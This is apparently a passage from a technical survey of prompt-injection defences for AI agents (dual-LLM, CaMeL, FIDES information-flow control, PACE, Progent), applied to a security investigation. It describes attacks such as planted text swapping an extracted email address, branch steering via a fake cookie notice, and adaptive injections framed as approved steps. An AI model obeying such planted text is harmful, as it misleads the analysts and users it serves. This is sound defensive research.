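Beurer-Kellner and colleagues proposed that untrusted input must have no way to trigger a consequential action. They describe six patterns for following that rule, including Willison's design. Three others differ mainly in how they keep untrusted text from influencing the choice of actions.

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent lists its tool calls before it reads any outside data and can't add to the list afterwards. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. Text planted in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can change what the email contains.

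A short list of tools may still be dangerous. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that has committed to finding and moving files. Planted text could make it find sensitive files and put them on a public network drive. Writing the list in advance is also difficult when each step depends on the last, as it usually does in an investigation. Google's triage agent, for example, makes a new plan after seeing its first results.

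The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate model without tools, then combines their answers. If the agent has to collect this month's invoices, each model reads one file and answers whether it is an invoice. Malicious text in a file can cause that file to be wrongly counted as an invoice but can't affect how the agent treats the other files. For logs, this would defeat the attack by Karanjai and colleagues that split planted text across several entries, because no model would read the pieces together. The same separation would make it harder to notice that several requests, each harmless by itself, add up to a break-in.

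In the code-then-execute pattern, the privileged model writes a small program that calls the tools and sends untrusted text to quarantined models. The program can include loops and conditions, so it can handle more varied tasks than a fixed list of steps can.

### Screening résumés

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten applications, and the one closest to assessing evidence is an assistant that screens résumés. An applicant can hide instructions in a résumé to rank that applicant first, or to ignore anyone who worked for a certain company. If a single model reads all the résumés together, one applicant can change everybody's ranking.

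The safer version gives each résumé to its own quarantined model, which fills in a fixed form with details such as years of experience and highest degree. The software then ranks the forms. To explain the result, the privileged model writes a template before any model reads a résumé, for example that candidate X is best because they have Y more years of experience than the others. The quarantined models supply each candidate's years of experience, and a program calculates Y by subtraction.

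Applicants can no longer sabotage their rivals this way, but hidden text can still make a quarantined model report twenty years of experience instead of two. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest showing the user which part of the résumé each answer came from. They also point out that an applicant could improve their ranking without any injection by sending a particularly good-looking résumé.

That is some comfort to a recruiter, who will probably interview the candidate and can ask about the missing eighteen years. But an intruder has no rivals to sabotage and only wants the agent to misjudge the intruder's own log entries. If the agent closes the alert as a result, there may be no later review to catch the mistake.

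### A safe plan with the wrong data

In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind identified a flaw in the dual-LLM design, and Willison (2025) acknowledged it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In the researchers' example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the name of the document. The privileged model plans to read the notes, extract the address and name, fetch the document and send it.

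An attacker who can write in the notes can't change this plan. But the quarantined model extracts the address, so planted text can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then carries out the plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

The web-server investigation has the same weakness. The privileged model's plan is to block ADDRESS, and the attacker can influence what ADDRESS contains. If the quarantined model returns the address of the company's payment provider, the firewall will cut off the company's payments.

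The DeepMind team's answer was CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". It follows the code-then-execute pattern. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python, a common programming language. For the web server, part of the program might look like this:

```
entries = search_log("upload folder")
address = ask_quarantined("Which address sent the commands?", entries)
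block_at_firewall(address)
```

A special interpreter runs the program one step at a time and records which sources each value came from and who may read it. Visitors wrote part of `entries`, so the interpreter treats `entries` as untrusted. It also treats `address` as untrusted because the quarantined model derived it from `entries`.

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. Willison gives the example of an assistant that can email a known, trusted address without asking but needs the user's approval to email an unfamiliar one. Similarly, a security team could let its agent block unfamiliar addresses but require approval before it blocks a supplier's. The record of permitted readers prevents leaks because the interpreter can refuse to send a document to anyone not listed.

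No language model takes part in these checks, so an attacker can't get an exception by writing persuasive text. CaMeL also lets a company use a large commercial model for planning and a smaller one on its own machines for reading. A police force could use a commercial model without sending it the contents of a seized disk.

The DeepMind team doesn't claim to have solved prompt injection. Somebody has to write and update the policies, and users may tire of approving requests. Narisetty and colleagues add that the records depend on correct labels at the start. If an analyst pastes an attacker's text into the request, CaMeL will treat it as trusted. The DeepMind team also showed that CaMeL can leak information indirectly, for instance when an attacker causes an error that depends on a secret.

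They also explicitly excluded attacks that only produce misleading text, such as a false summary. That limit is reasonable for an assistant whose worst mistakes are actions, but an investigator's main product is often a report, and an attacker may only need to get a false statement into it.

### How much work the agents still do

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks involving office work, banking, travel and messaging, with planted instructions in the data. Narisetty and colleagues cite the CaMeL team's own results with OpenAI's o3 model. With attacks present, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks and the undefended agent completed 84%. No attacks succeeded among those CaMeL was designed to stop. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent, so it would cost nearly three times as much to run.

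CaMeL reduces task completion much more for weaker models. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL on 15 open models, most of them small enough for a workstation. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, compared with 2,322 against the undefended agents. But when there were no attacks, the agents completed only 24.9% of tasks with CaMeL, compared with 59.4% without it. The privileged models often wrote programs that wouldn't run, and one model failed to produce a working program in 68% of trials. CaMeL also used more than three times as many tokens, partly because of repeated attempts to repair the programs.

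Security figures alone can make this sort of design look better than it is, since a broken program is safe only because it does nothing. A laboratory that wants to keep evidence on its own machines may have to use models of this size. CaMeL would then protect it well, but people would still have to do most of the work.

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) also found that CaMeL made a model much less useful. It tested GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent, cheap OpenAI model that resisted all 40 AgentDojo attacks in the sample without any defence. The researchers then rewrote the attacks to fit the topic of the user's request, take effect only under certain conditions, and change the content of an action instead of adding a new one. The rewritten attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time against the undefended model. With CaMeL they succeeded 2.5% of the time, but the model completed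 only 27.5% of the users' tasks. With a filter that used another language model to remove suspected instructions, 7.5% of the attacks succeeded and the model completed 90% of the tasks.

Across 40 cases, one attack succeeded against CaMeL and three against the filter, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference in completed tasks is much too large to be chance. But Chang's rewritten attacks were not adapted to either defence, and Nasr and colleagues broke filters of this general kind by adapting their attacks. A company choosing between the two has to estimate how determined its attackers are likely to be.

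Narisetty and colleagues object that researchers have mostly tested CaMeL and similar designs on fixed collections of attacks. They tried an adaptive attack on Progent, a defence that checks each tool call against a set of permissions. It succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. This is mildly encouraging for defences that put the check outside the model, but the result comes from one handwritten attack on one small model, and CaMeL works differently from Progent.

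These designs also suit some tasks less well than others. CaMeL's privileged model has to write the code that handles a tool's output before the tool runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, reports that its developers had to add each tool's exact output format to its description. A security team can do this once for its log-search tool, because the logs always have the same fields. It is much harder for a seized disk, which may contain databases from apps that nobody in the laboratory has seen.

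Agents that use a computer by looking at the screen have a similar problem, since the planner can't know what will appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has the privileged model write a plan with a branch for each likely situation, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks, and about half the steps in a plan went unused. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models without the restriction.

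Xu and colleagues propose CapLite, a design in which the model must specify every change it will make before it reads any data. An ordinary program then checks that each recipient, amount or other target appears in the user's request. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, and CapLite completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with less than a fifth of the tokens. But planted text can still affect what the agent reads and reports, and their attack success rate excludes attacks that targeted only the final answer. CapLite's plans also can't branch on what the agent finds, so the agent couldn't decide whether to close an alert.

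### What a fixed answer blocks

Structured output restricts the quarantined model's answer to a fixed form, so the privileged model can receive information about the evidence without processing the evidence itself. *The Archestra Dual LLM Pattern* (Iskhakov, 2025) describes a version from the company Archestra, inspired by Guess Who?, a children's game in which players identify a hidden character by asking yes/no questions.

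*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an agent can do with such answers. The quarantined model could return only numbers, yes/no answers and choices from a developer-approved list. It could also return only a limited number of values at once, because a long series of numbers could spell out a sentence.

This works because limiting the possible answers limits how much information they can carry. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so a yes/no answer carries at most one bit. Ten yes/no answers allow 1,024 combinations, and a developer can make sure that none of them works as an instruction. A hundred characters of ordinary text can carry more than 600 bits, which is enough for a command.

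Jacob and colleagues built three agents this way, and none of their attacks on these agents succeeded. Without the defense, a scheduling agent revealed private calendar entries in 63% of its conversations. With fixed answers, it revealed none and arranged meetings just as well. A shopping agent also worked as well as before. Its quarantined model gave each customer review two scores, and the privileged model saw only the median scores and the number of reviews. A single planted review can barely change a median, but an intruder who can write a thousand log lines could change one easily.

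The third agent repaired software faults, and its success rate fell from 68.3% to 45.0%. Its privileged model never received the users' descriptions of the faults. It had to work from a category, an estimate of the repair's extent, a list of relevant files and line numbers, and a repair plan written from the same restricted information. This result may be the best guide to what an investigator would lose, because a bug report, like a case file, often depends on details that nobody could have listed in advance.

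A fixed layout that still allows free text is weaker than a fixed set of answers. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested 649 attacks that had worked on a single agent using GPT-5 mini. Putting the messages between agents into JSON, a standard layout with labelled fields, left 14.18% of the attacks working. Separating access to the tools, without the fixed layout, left two working (0.31%). The two measures together stopped them all. Even short text fields may be risky. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggested limiting software function names to 30 characters, but Willison, reviewing their patterns, doubted that this was short enough, because an attacker could fit a dangerous command and an excuse for it into a single name.

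### What a fixed answer lets through

Jacob and colleagues say their method doesn't prevent misinformation. When the privileged model asks only whether the log shows an attack, an intruder needs just one bit, rather than 600, to change the answer from "yes" to "no". Planted text misled Kim's message analyser even with fixed labels.

Foerster and colleagues describe a similar attack, which they call branch steering. The attacker can't add a step to the plan but can deceive the model that looks at the screen, so that the agent takes a harmful branch already in the plan. In one version, an advertisement contains a fake cookie notice. Because the plan includes a branch for dealing with cookie notices, the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's website. An investigator's plan nearly always has a branch for closing the alert, and an intruder would have an obvious reason to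 target it.

More detailed answers give the privileged model more to check but also give the attacker more to influence. The options in the web-server case might look like this.

| Allowed answer | What the privileged model learns | What planted text can still cause |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, no or can't tell | Whether the log shows an attack | A wrong verdict |
| A choice from a list, such as web shell, password guessing or authorised test | What kind of activity the log shows | A wrong choice |
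| A verdict with the numbers of the relevant log lines | Where to find the supporting evidence | A wrong verdict supported by irrelevant lines |
| A paragraph of explanation | The reasons, including any doubts | A new instruction that the privileged model may obey |

The third option keeps a useful part of the explanation. Like the citations that Pandey and Bhujang suggest, the line numbers let an analyst check what the verdict relies on, and the Controller can fetch those lines from the original log. But the line numbers wouldn't reveal important lines that the quarantined model left out.

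Some doubts can also fit into a fixed form. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep working across several requests, forbids its quarantined model from adding commentary but tells it to report failure explicitly where the form allows. An investigator's form should always include such an option. An attacker might force the model to answer "can't tell", but the alert would then go to a person, which intruders rarely want. A form is less suited to unexpected observations, such as commands that look like a professional test but came at an odd hour from a country where the company has no contractors.

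The Controller can still show the analyst a full explanation without showing it to the privileged model, but an attacker may have influenced that text. Willison describes how a hijacked quarantined model could hide private data in a block of code and persuade the user to paste the code into a website. In an investigation, an attacker could more simply use the explanation to persuade the analyst that nothing had happened.

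### A case manager in reverse

Like the case-manager model, the dual-LLM design separates the role in charge from the examiner, but it protects the role in charge. The privileged model decides what to do and never receives the evidence, while the quarantined model examines the evidence, including everything the attacker wrote. Willison separated the roles to protect the tools, rather than to protect the examiner's judgement as laboratories do.

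The quarantined model is therefore as exposed to misleading context as any ordinary agent. The privileged model can't correct its mistakes, because it has no evidence to check the answer against. When the FBI wrongly matched Mayfield's fingerprint, the head of the unit could at least look at the prints. The privileged model receives only the word "no", whether the log was plainly harmless or a planted claim tipped a close decision. Courts likewise can't tell from a fingerprint examiner's "identification" how close the decision was.

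The dual-LLM design makes some forensic precautions easy to add. The Controller chooses what the quarantined model sees with each question, much as a case manager does for a forensic examiner. It can also put the same question to two copies of the quarantined model, giving one only the fields that the company's machines generated and the other the full log entries, including text from visitors. If the first copy answers "yes" and the second answers "no", the visitors' text probably changed the answer, and the alert should go to a person. Models sometimes give different answers to the same input, so the Controller would need to repeat the question a few times. This arrangement resembles linear sequential unmasking with a fresh examiner at each stage. Nobody appears to have tested it on planted evidence.

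Sending the quarantined model as little as possible also helps keep secrets from leaking. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses several defences with computer-checked proofs. For the dual-LLM design, it assumes that an injection can corrupt only the quarantined model's answer, but that the attacker can make that answer depend on anything sent with the question, including secrets. If the question includes an informant's name, planted text might get the name into a summary that goes outside the company. Forensic laboratories withhold irrelevant information to prevent bias, and doing the same here would prevent this leak.

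Dongol also examined the simpler precaution of taking tools away from a single agent before it reads untrusted text. If the software removes every tool that an injection could use and never gives them back, under the proof's assumptions an injection can't leak anything that the agent wouldn't have revealed anyway. Removing the tools even slightly later leaves a gap in which the agent has read the text and can still act. The proof covers leaks but not wrong verdicts. Because the agent can't use those tools after reading the evidence, the precaution suits an agent that writes reports better than one that closes alerts.

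Keeping the planner away from the evidence has a further drawback. A human case manager who reads a surprising result can order another test, but the privileged model receives only the answers to its questions. If the log shows that the intruder moved on to the payroll server, and no question covers other machines, the investigation stops at the web server. A developer could add a question about which other machines the log mentions and use the company's own list of machines as the allowed answers. The privileged model could then trace the intruder to the payroll server without reading the log. Nobody can draw up a similar list for a seized laptop, where the most important document may concern a person or place the police have never heard of.

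## FIDES and information-flow control

CaMeL checks where a value came from before it runs a tool, but its privileged model has to write the whole program before seeing any evidence. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, by Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), describes a system called FIDES. It applies a similar check to an agent that can choose each step after seeing the last result, which is how investigations usually go.

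### Labels and how they combine

Information-flow control attaches labels to data, carries them through every step of a computation, and checks them before the program acts. Computer scientists developed it in the 1970s for ordinary software. A confidentiality label records who may read a piece of data. An integrity label records whether the data, or anything used to produce it, came from an untrusted source.

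In the simplest version, integrity is either trusted or untrusted, and confidentiality is either public or secret. The labels have an order, written ⊑, from less to more restrictive, so trusted ⊑ untrusted and public ⊑ secret. A program can safely treat trusted data as untrusted, since this only adds restrictions, but the reverse is dangerous.

When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels, written ⊔. The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. For example, (trusted, secret) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, secret). Labels with this kind of order and join form a lattice.

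Labels can also be sets of people. A confidentiality label can list everyone who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both, so the join of the two labels is their intersection. An integrity label can list everyone who could have written the data. If the same two groups could write to the files, any of the four people could have influenced the summary, so the join is the union.

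Ordinary software can track a value from one variable to the next. This is much harder inside a language model, because any word in the context window might affect any word of the answer. Costa and colleagues therefore assume that every word does, and they label each answer with the join of the labels of everything the model read. Under this form of taint tracking, one untrusted log entry taints everything the model writes after reading it.

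### How FIDES hides and reveals data

In FIDES, software called the planner runs the ordinary agent loop. The planner receives the latest message and either sends the conversation to the model, runs a tool the model requested, or finishes with a reply to the user. Before any tool runs, a policy engine checks the labels on the request. The engine applies fixed rules, so an attacker can't use persuasive text to get an exception.

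Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. An agent may take a consequential action only if the request and all its arguments are trusted, and it may send data in a message only if everyone who can read the message is allowed to read the data.

An ordinary agent would soon become useless under these policies, because its first untrusted search result would taint the whole conversation. FIDES therefore compares the label of each field in a result with the label of the conversation. If the field's label is more restrictive, the planner stores the contents in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can read the other fields directly. Willison's dual-LLM design, by contrast, hides every result, including those the model could safely read.

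The model can pass a variable to a tool without reading it. If it needs to know the contents, it can either reveal them, which taints the conversation, or ask a quarantined model a question and restrict the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no. FIDES stores the answer in a new variable and adds the answer's type to the variable's label. A company can then write a policy that lets an agent act on an untrusted yes/no answer but not on untrusted free text, which could contain an instruction.

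### The labels in the web-server case

Suppose an analyst asks the agent to investigate the web-shell alert and close it if it is a false alarm. Only the security team may read about the incident, so everything starts out secret. The table shows how the labels change, assuming for now that the server's own records are trustworthy.

| Data or request | Integrity | Confidentiality | What FIDES does |
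|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst's request | Trusted | Secret | Shows it to the model |
| A request to search the log | Trusted | Secret | Runs the search |
| Times, senders' addresses and status codes | Trusted | Secret | Shows them to the model |
| Page addresses and user-agent fields | Untrusted | Secret | Stores them as LOGTEXT |
| The quarantined model's yes/no answer about LOGTEXT | Untrusted | Secret | Stores it as ANSWER |
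| The conversation after the model reveals ANSWER | Untrusted | Secret | Lets the investigation continue |
| A request to close the alert | Untrusted | Secret | Refuses |
| The report to the analyst | Untrusted | Secret | Delivers it |

When the model reveals ANSWER, the conversation's label becomes (trusted, secret) ⊔ (untrusted, secret) = (untrusted, secret), and every later request inherits it. The policy engine then blocks the agent from closing an alert, because that is a consequential action. The agent can still write its report, because FIDES doesn't count a reply to the user as consequential and the analyst may read secret data. The confidentiality policy would block the agent from emailing the same report to a supplier.

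FIDES would also block the agent from closing the alert if it were a false alarm and nobody had planted anything, because the label depends on who could have written the text. A company that bought the agent to close thousands of false alarms would instead get a report on each one.

The company could relax the policy and let the agent close alerts based on an untrusted yes/no answer. Costa and colleagues give the example of an assistant that checks whether an email asks for a meeting and, if so, adds it to a calendar. A wrong answer there usually does little harm. But a single wrong answer about an alert could let an intruder go undetected, so the relaxed policy would be a poor choice for closing alerts.

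The agent could also close the alert without reading the visitors' text. If it decides from only times, addresses and status codes, the conversation stays trusted. Something similar happened by accident in the FIDES tests, when a user asked an agent to change a bank password if there had been a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the amounts and dates, but FIDES had hidden the descriptions. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without checking the description. This broke no policy, since no untrusted text had influenced the decision, but the agent had ignored evidence it needed.

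### Fixed errands and investigations

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls, ending in the same reply, solves it whatever the data are. If S(d) is the set of sequences that solve the task when the data are d, this means that ⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, where the intersection is over all possible d. Otherwise the task is data-dependent.

Sending last night's log entries to an analyst is a data-independent task because the agent can search the log and send the variable that contains the result without reading the entries. Sending a summary is also data-independent, since a quarantined model can write it and the agent can send it unread.

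An investigation is data-dependent, meaning that the right next search depends on what the agent has already found. If the log shows that someone ran commands, the agent has to find out what they did. If the intruder moved on to the payroll server, the agent has to search that server as well. The planner therefore has to learn something from the evidence, most of which is untrusted. Strict isolation stops an investigator from following leads like these, though it has little effect on tasks whose steps are fixed in advance.

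FIDES can follow leads in the evidence better than a design in which the planner never sees it. Its model can read the log text, notice the payroll server and search it, as long as the company's policy allows searches in an untrusted conversation. After that, the agent can't take consequential actions, but it can still do everything else. However, the model has also read any instruction planted in the text, which might cause it to stop searching. No policy check would catch that, because stopping doesn't require a tool call.

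### What the guarantee covers

For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues show that taint tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Under this property, if an agent makes the same sequence of tool calls on two sets of data that differ only in their secrets, the effects an outsider can observe are the same. This rules out copying a secret, or anything calculated from it, to a public place. The proof treats the model as deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output.

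The comparison keeps the sequence of tool calls fixed, so it leaves out anything an outsider could learn from the choice of sequence, a kind of leak called an implicit flow. For example, an agent might read a secret list of informants and send a standard public notice to an internet provider only if a certain name is on the list. The notice contains no secret, but anyone who sees it arrive can work out that the name is on the list.

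Noninterference, a stronger property, would also prevent this leak. Costa and colleagues decided it was too restrictive, because an agent that had read a secret could then use almost no tools with publicly visible effects. Their guarantee also does not cover what an outsider could learn from the timing or size of messages.

Information-flow control depends on correct labels. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. Somebody also has to know which labels are correct. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey, calls it a strong assumption that ordinary users can say which tools or agents to trust. In a security team, the labels should probably come from whoever knows which log fields a visitor can write to.

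The guarantee doesn't cover whether a statement is true. In one test attack, planted text makes a travel assistant recommend a particular place. FIDES lets the recommendation through with an untrusted label, and the software can either display the label beside the text or withhold the text because of it. FIDES would treat a planted claim in an investigator's report the same way.

### Results in 2025

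Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark also used for CaMeL. With GPT-4o and no policies, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the policies on, none succeeded against either. The benchmark's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers rejected them after checking by hand. In some cases the benchmark had counted a tool call that the policy had blocked.

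The policies therefore provided the security, and FIDES helped the agent complete more tasks under them. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed an average of 50% of the tasks across the benchmark's four areas, compared with 42% for a basic agent under the same policies. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 61% and the basic agent 44%. Without policies, the basic agent completed 84% with either model.

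The results for o1 show where the loss was greatest. All figures are percentages.

| Area | Data-dependent tasks | Completed by basic agent, no policies | Completed by basic agent, with policies | Completed by FIDES, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 5.0 | 70.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 10.0 | 82.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 43.8 | 96.2 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack messaging | 42.9 | 87.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |

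In office work, where few tasks are data-dependent, FIDES did nearly as well as an unprotected agent. It did 40 percentage points worse in banking and 33 points worse in messaging. Other differences between the areas probably contributed to this gap, but an AI investigator's results would likely be closer to those for banking than to those for office work.

The tests were also easier than the formal description suggests. The policy for consequential actions ignored the labels of the arguments, so an agent could have blocked an internet address that a quarantined model had picked out of untrusted text. Google DeepMind found the same weakness in the dual-LLM design. The tested version also didn't force the quarantined model's answers into a fixed form, so the results don't show how safe it would be to act on untrusted yes/no answers.

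A later comparison in *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) was much less favourable to FIDES. Li and colleagues ran it on WASP, a benchmark for web agents, and the most successful type of attack worked 24% to 40% of the time, depending on the model. The same type of attack worked less often against an agent with no defence. Li and colleagues were testing a competing design, and the result may reflect how they set FIDES up, though a company using FIDES would also have to set it up.

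### Label creep

Labels in these systems only become more restrictive, so as a task goes on, more data is labeled untrusted or secret and the policies forbid more actions. This is called label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep in teams of agents, without a language model. They generated random tasks of up to 20 tool calls and counted how many calls introduced a restrictive label or ran under one.

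Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly, because the data didn't pass through other agents on the way. They also spread less when only a few specific agents had the sensitive tools, and when the team had more agents. But if every agent can talk to every other, the number of links to monitor grows from 10 with five agents to 190 with twenty. Gregory and colleagues conclude that no arrangement fully prevents label creep, so these systems also need a controlled way to relax labels. Rearranging the agents would help even less in an investigation, because nearly every tool returns untrusted data.

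Another approach is to drop labels that come from inputs the model's answer didn't use. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that estimates which inputs an answer used. The tool examines the model's attention, the weights that determine how much it draws on each earlier token. A model can attend to text without using it, so Sightline learns from labelled examples which attention patterns indicate use. The researchers then set its threshold so that it misses no more than a chosen share of the inputs that mattered.

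Sightline was tested on 120 tool-call steps recorded from an AgentDojo agent under attack. It removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9% of the inputs that mattered. A policy that blocked actions with an untrusted label stopped all 34 calls that carried out an attack.

If an agent has read both the process records and the visitor's claim, Sightline could estimate whether the claim affected the verdict, which human examiners can't do for their own verdicts. If it did, the untrusted label is correct and the agent still can't close the alert. The limit on missed inputs depends on new cases resembling the examples used to set the threshold, and an attacker has good reason to make them differ. Xu and colleagues prove that text a model barely attends to can still decide its answer, so an attacker might search for such text.

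*SPA* makes the labels stricter to control implicit flows. Its planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and a program checks the plan's labels. Each step also gets a label for the conditions under which it runs. If the plan is to close the alert when the log shows no attack, that condition depends on untrusted text, so everything that follows from it is untrusted too. The program rejects the plan before it starts, so the analyst doesn't even get a report.

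On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in four of 949 runs without the label check and in none with it. With no attack present, the check reduced the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%, mostly because it rejected plans that used untrusted data in a sensitive action. About 53% of all runs ended in such a rejection. The model, GPT-5.4 nano, was small, and a better planner might find more plans that pass the check, but many ordinary tasks require acting on outside information.

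### Checking what the user authorised

Some systems check whether the user authorised an action, which avoids much of the label creep. In one of them, Progent, a language model writes the permissions for tool calls and can update them during the task, so an attacker might try to influence that model.

Narisetty and colleagues tried this in June 2026 with planted text that presented the attacker's action as a necessary, already approved step. The adapted attack did no better than the standard one, and Progent kept the success rates of both far below the 25.8% that standard attacks reached with no defence. The test used one small model, one wording of the attack, and only eight user tasks from each of three areas, with three repetitions. In one area no attack worked even without a defence, so the result depends on the other two. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the gentler wording also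 made the agent less likely to obey. Progent reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

Just before a tool runs, PACE (published in October 2026) looks for recorded paths from untrusted or secret data to a harmful effect. It also checks that the effect falls within what the user asked for, based only on the user's own message. Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three models. It had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. Agents using it completed nearly as many tasks as unprotected ones.

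In an adaptive test, a program searched for text that would make the agent do something outside the user's request. It succeeded on 21 of 30 targets without a defence and on none with PACE. With so few targets, the true success rate against PACE could be as high as 11%.

The version of PACE in these tests was looser than the one in the mathematical analysis. If the path check would block an action but the user's request covers it, the tested version can let the action through. This explains part of its usefulness, but it also creates a problem for an investigator. In the web-server case, the analyst asked the agent to close the alert if it was a false alarm, so the request covers closing it. If an attacker's planted claim gets the alert closed, the agent hasn't exceeded its authority. Narisetty and colleagues say that attacks using only authorised actions remain untested against Progent.

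### An automatic chain of custody

Information-flow control automatically records where data came from, so it doesn't depend on the model to cite its sources. If an agent saves the visitor's claim of an authorised test as a fact, the claim keeps its untrusted label.

The label has to survive in storage, but many systems keep labels only for a single run. *MemLineage* (2026) describes an agent memory that saves each entry with its label and protects both with the writer's cryptographic signature. Changing the label without the writer's key invalidates the signature.

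A label doesn't show whether a statement is true, even when the source is trusted. For example, a company's register of authorised tests may be out of date, and an agent that relies on it can make a mistake even though every label is correct.

### When nearly all the evidence is untrusted

A forensic examiner has to decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and two labels, trusted and untrusted, are too few for that. The table for the web-server case treated the server's own records as trusted, but if the intruder controls the server, those records should be untrusted too. The record of eleven commands then has the same label as the visitor's sentence about an authorised test, although the record would be much harder to forge. On a seized laptop, nearly every file would be labelled untrusted.

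Labels that list possible writers are more informative. The user-agent field could have come from any visitor, the process records from the operating system or someone with administrator rights, and the register from a few managers. The label on a verdict based on all three would list everyone who could have influenced it, though the analyst would still have to decide what to believe.

A company could also use several levels of trust. In *APPA* (2026), each label contains a set of permitted readers and a trust level, and combined data gets the lowest trust level among its parts. Visitors' text might have level 0, the server's records level 1, copies held on another machine level 2, and the register level 3. A verdict based on both the register and a visitor's text would have level 0.

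Taking the lowest level makes sense when a conclusion needs every item to be true, but it works badly when items support each other. If two independent level 1 records agree that commands ran, an examiner would be more confident than with either record alone, but the combined finding stays at level 1. If a level 0 source then agrees as well, the finding drops to level 0. Labels can prevent an agent from misusing evidence, but combining them can never raise the level of trust, so someone still has to weigh the evidence.

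The labels are also little help to an analyst if every report is marked "untrusted", because people soon ignore a warning that never changes. Labeling each statement separately would be better. A report could then cite the process records for the count of commands and present the claim of a test as a quotation from a visitor.

### Who may endorse a finding

If an agent may never act on untrusted data, it can't close most alerts until someone approves the findings it relies on. In information-flow control, changing a finding's label from untrusted to trusted is called endorsement. A mistaken endorsement lets the agent act on data it shouldn't trust, so it matters who makes the endorsement and why.

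The model that read the evidence shouldn't be able to endorse its own answer. SPA prevents this by giving the quarantined model's output the same restrictions as its input. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might endorse a document after a prompt-injection detector has cleared it, but warn against relying too much on such detectors. A detector's clearance would be a poor reason for an investigator to trust a document, since these detectors miss planted claims.

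An ordinary program can endorse a narrow fact after checking it. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a system in which a model may propose a value from untrusted text, but trusted code must validate it and release it for one particular purpose. For example, a log may supply the name of a file that failed, but copying the word "approved" from the log can't mark a change as approved. The agents safely completed 231 of 400 coding tasks, and no unauthorised value or action got through.

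In the web-server case, a program could take the sender's address and the time from a network device's log, then look for a matching entry in the register of authorised tests. If the address, the server and the hours all match, the program could endorse the finding that this was an authorised test, and the agent could close the alert. The program would not use the visitor's sentence, so an intruder would gain nothing by claiming to be a tester.

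Other findings need a person's judgement. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that shows the exact value awaiting approval, its source and the user's original instruction. A person or a checking model then approves the value for use with one named tool, and the system logs the decision. The researchers proved that untrusted data from memory can reach a sensitive tool only through such an approval. They note that "trusted" in their system refers to the data's origin and authorisation, not its correctness.

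A PerMIT approval covers later uses of the same value with the same tool, whatever the purpose or date. That is convenient, but an internet address that belongs to a contractor in March may belong to somebody else by September. A security team should probably limit each approval to one case or give it an expiry date. It should also record the reasons for the approval in case it has to withdraw it.

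An analyst who sees only the agent's conclusion will tend to approve it, so the most important endorsements need a blind check like Houston's.

PerMIT can also add up approvals from different users until an entry needs no further confirmation. Jiang and colleagues prove that the risk of accepting a poisoned entry falls as the community grows, given assumptions about, among other things, the approvers' accuracy and the number of identities an attacker controls. But the approvers' errors may be related, as fingerprint examiners' are, so approvers should work separately and, where possible, check different sources.

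Endorsing small findings also helps. An analyst can compare the process records with a network log and confirm that a command program started eleven times. To confirm that the activity was harmless, the analyst would have to vouch for the whole investigation, including anything the agent failed to look for.

Some actions need more proof than others. FIDES lets a company choose a policy for each tool, so an agent could raise an alert's priority based on untrusted evidence but need an endorsed finding to close it.

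The police have no register to consult for a seized laptop. If a chat on it mentions a meeting, an examiner can endorse that the message was on the disk. To endorse that the meeting took place, the examiner would need evidence the owner couldn't have written, such as the phone company's location records. Without such evidence, the report should present the meeting as a claim made in the chat and leave the court to decide how much weight to give it.
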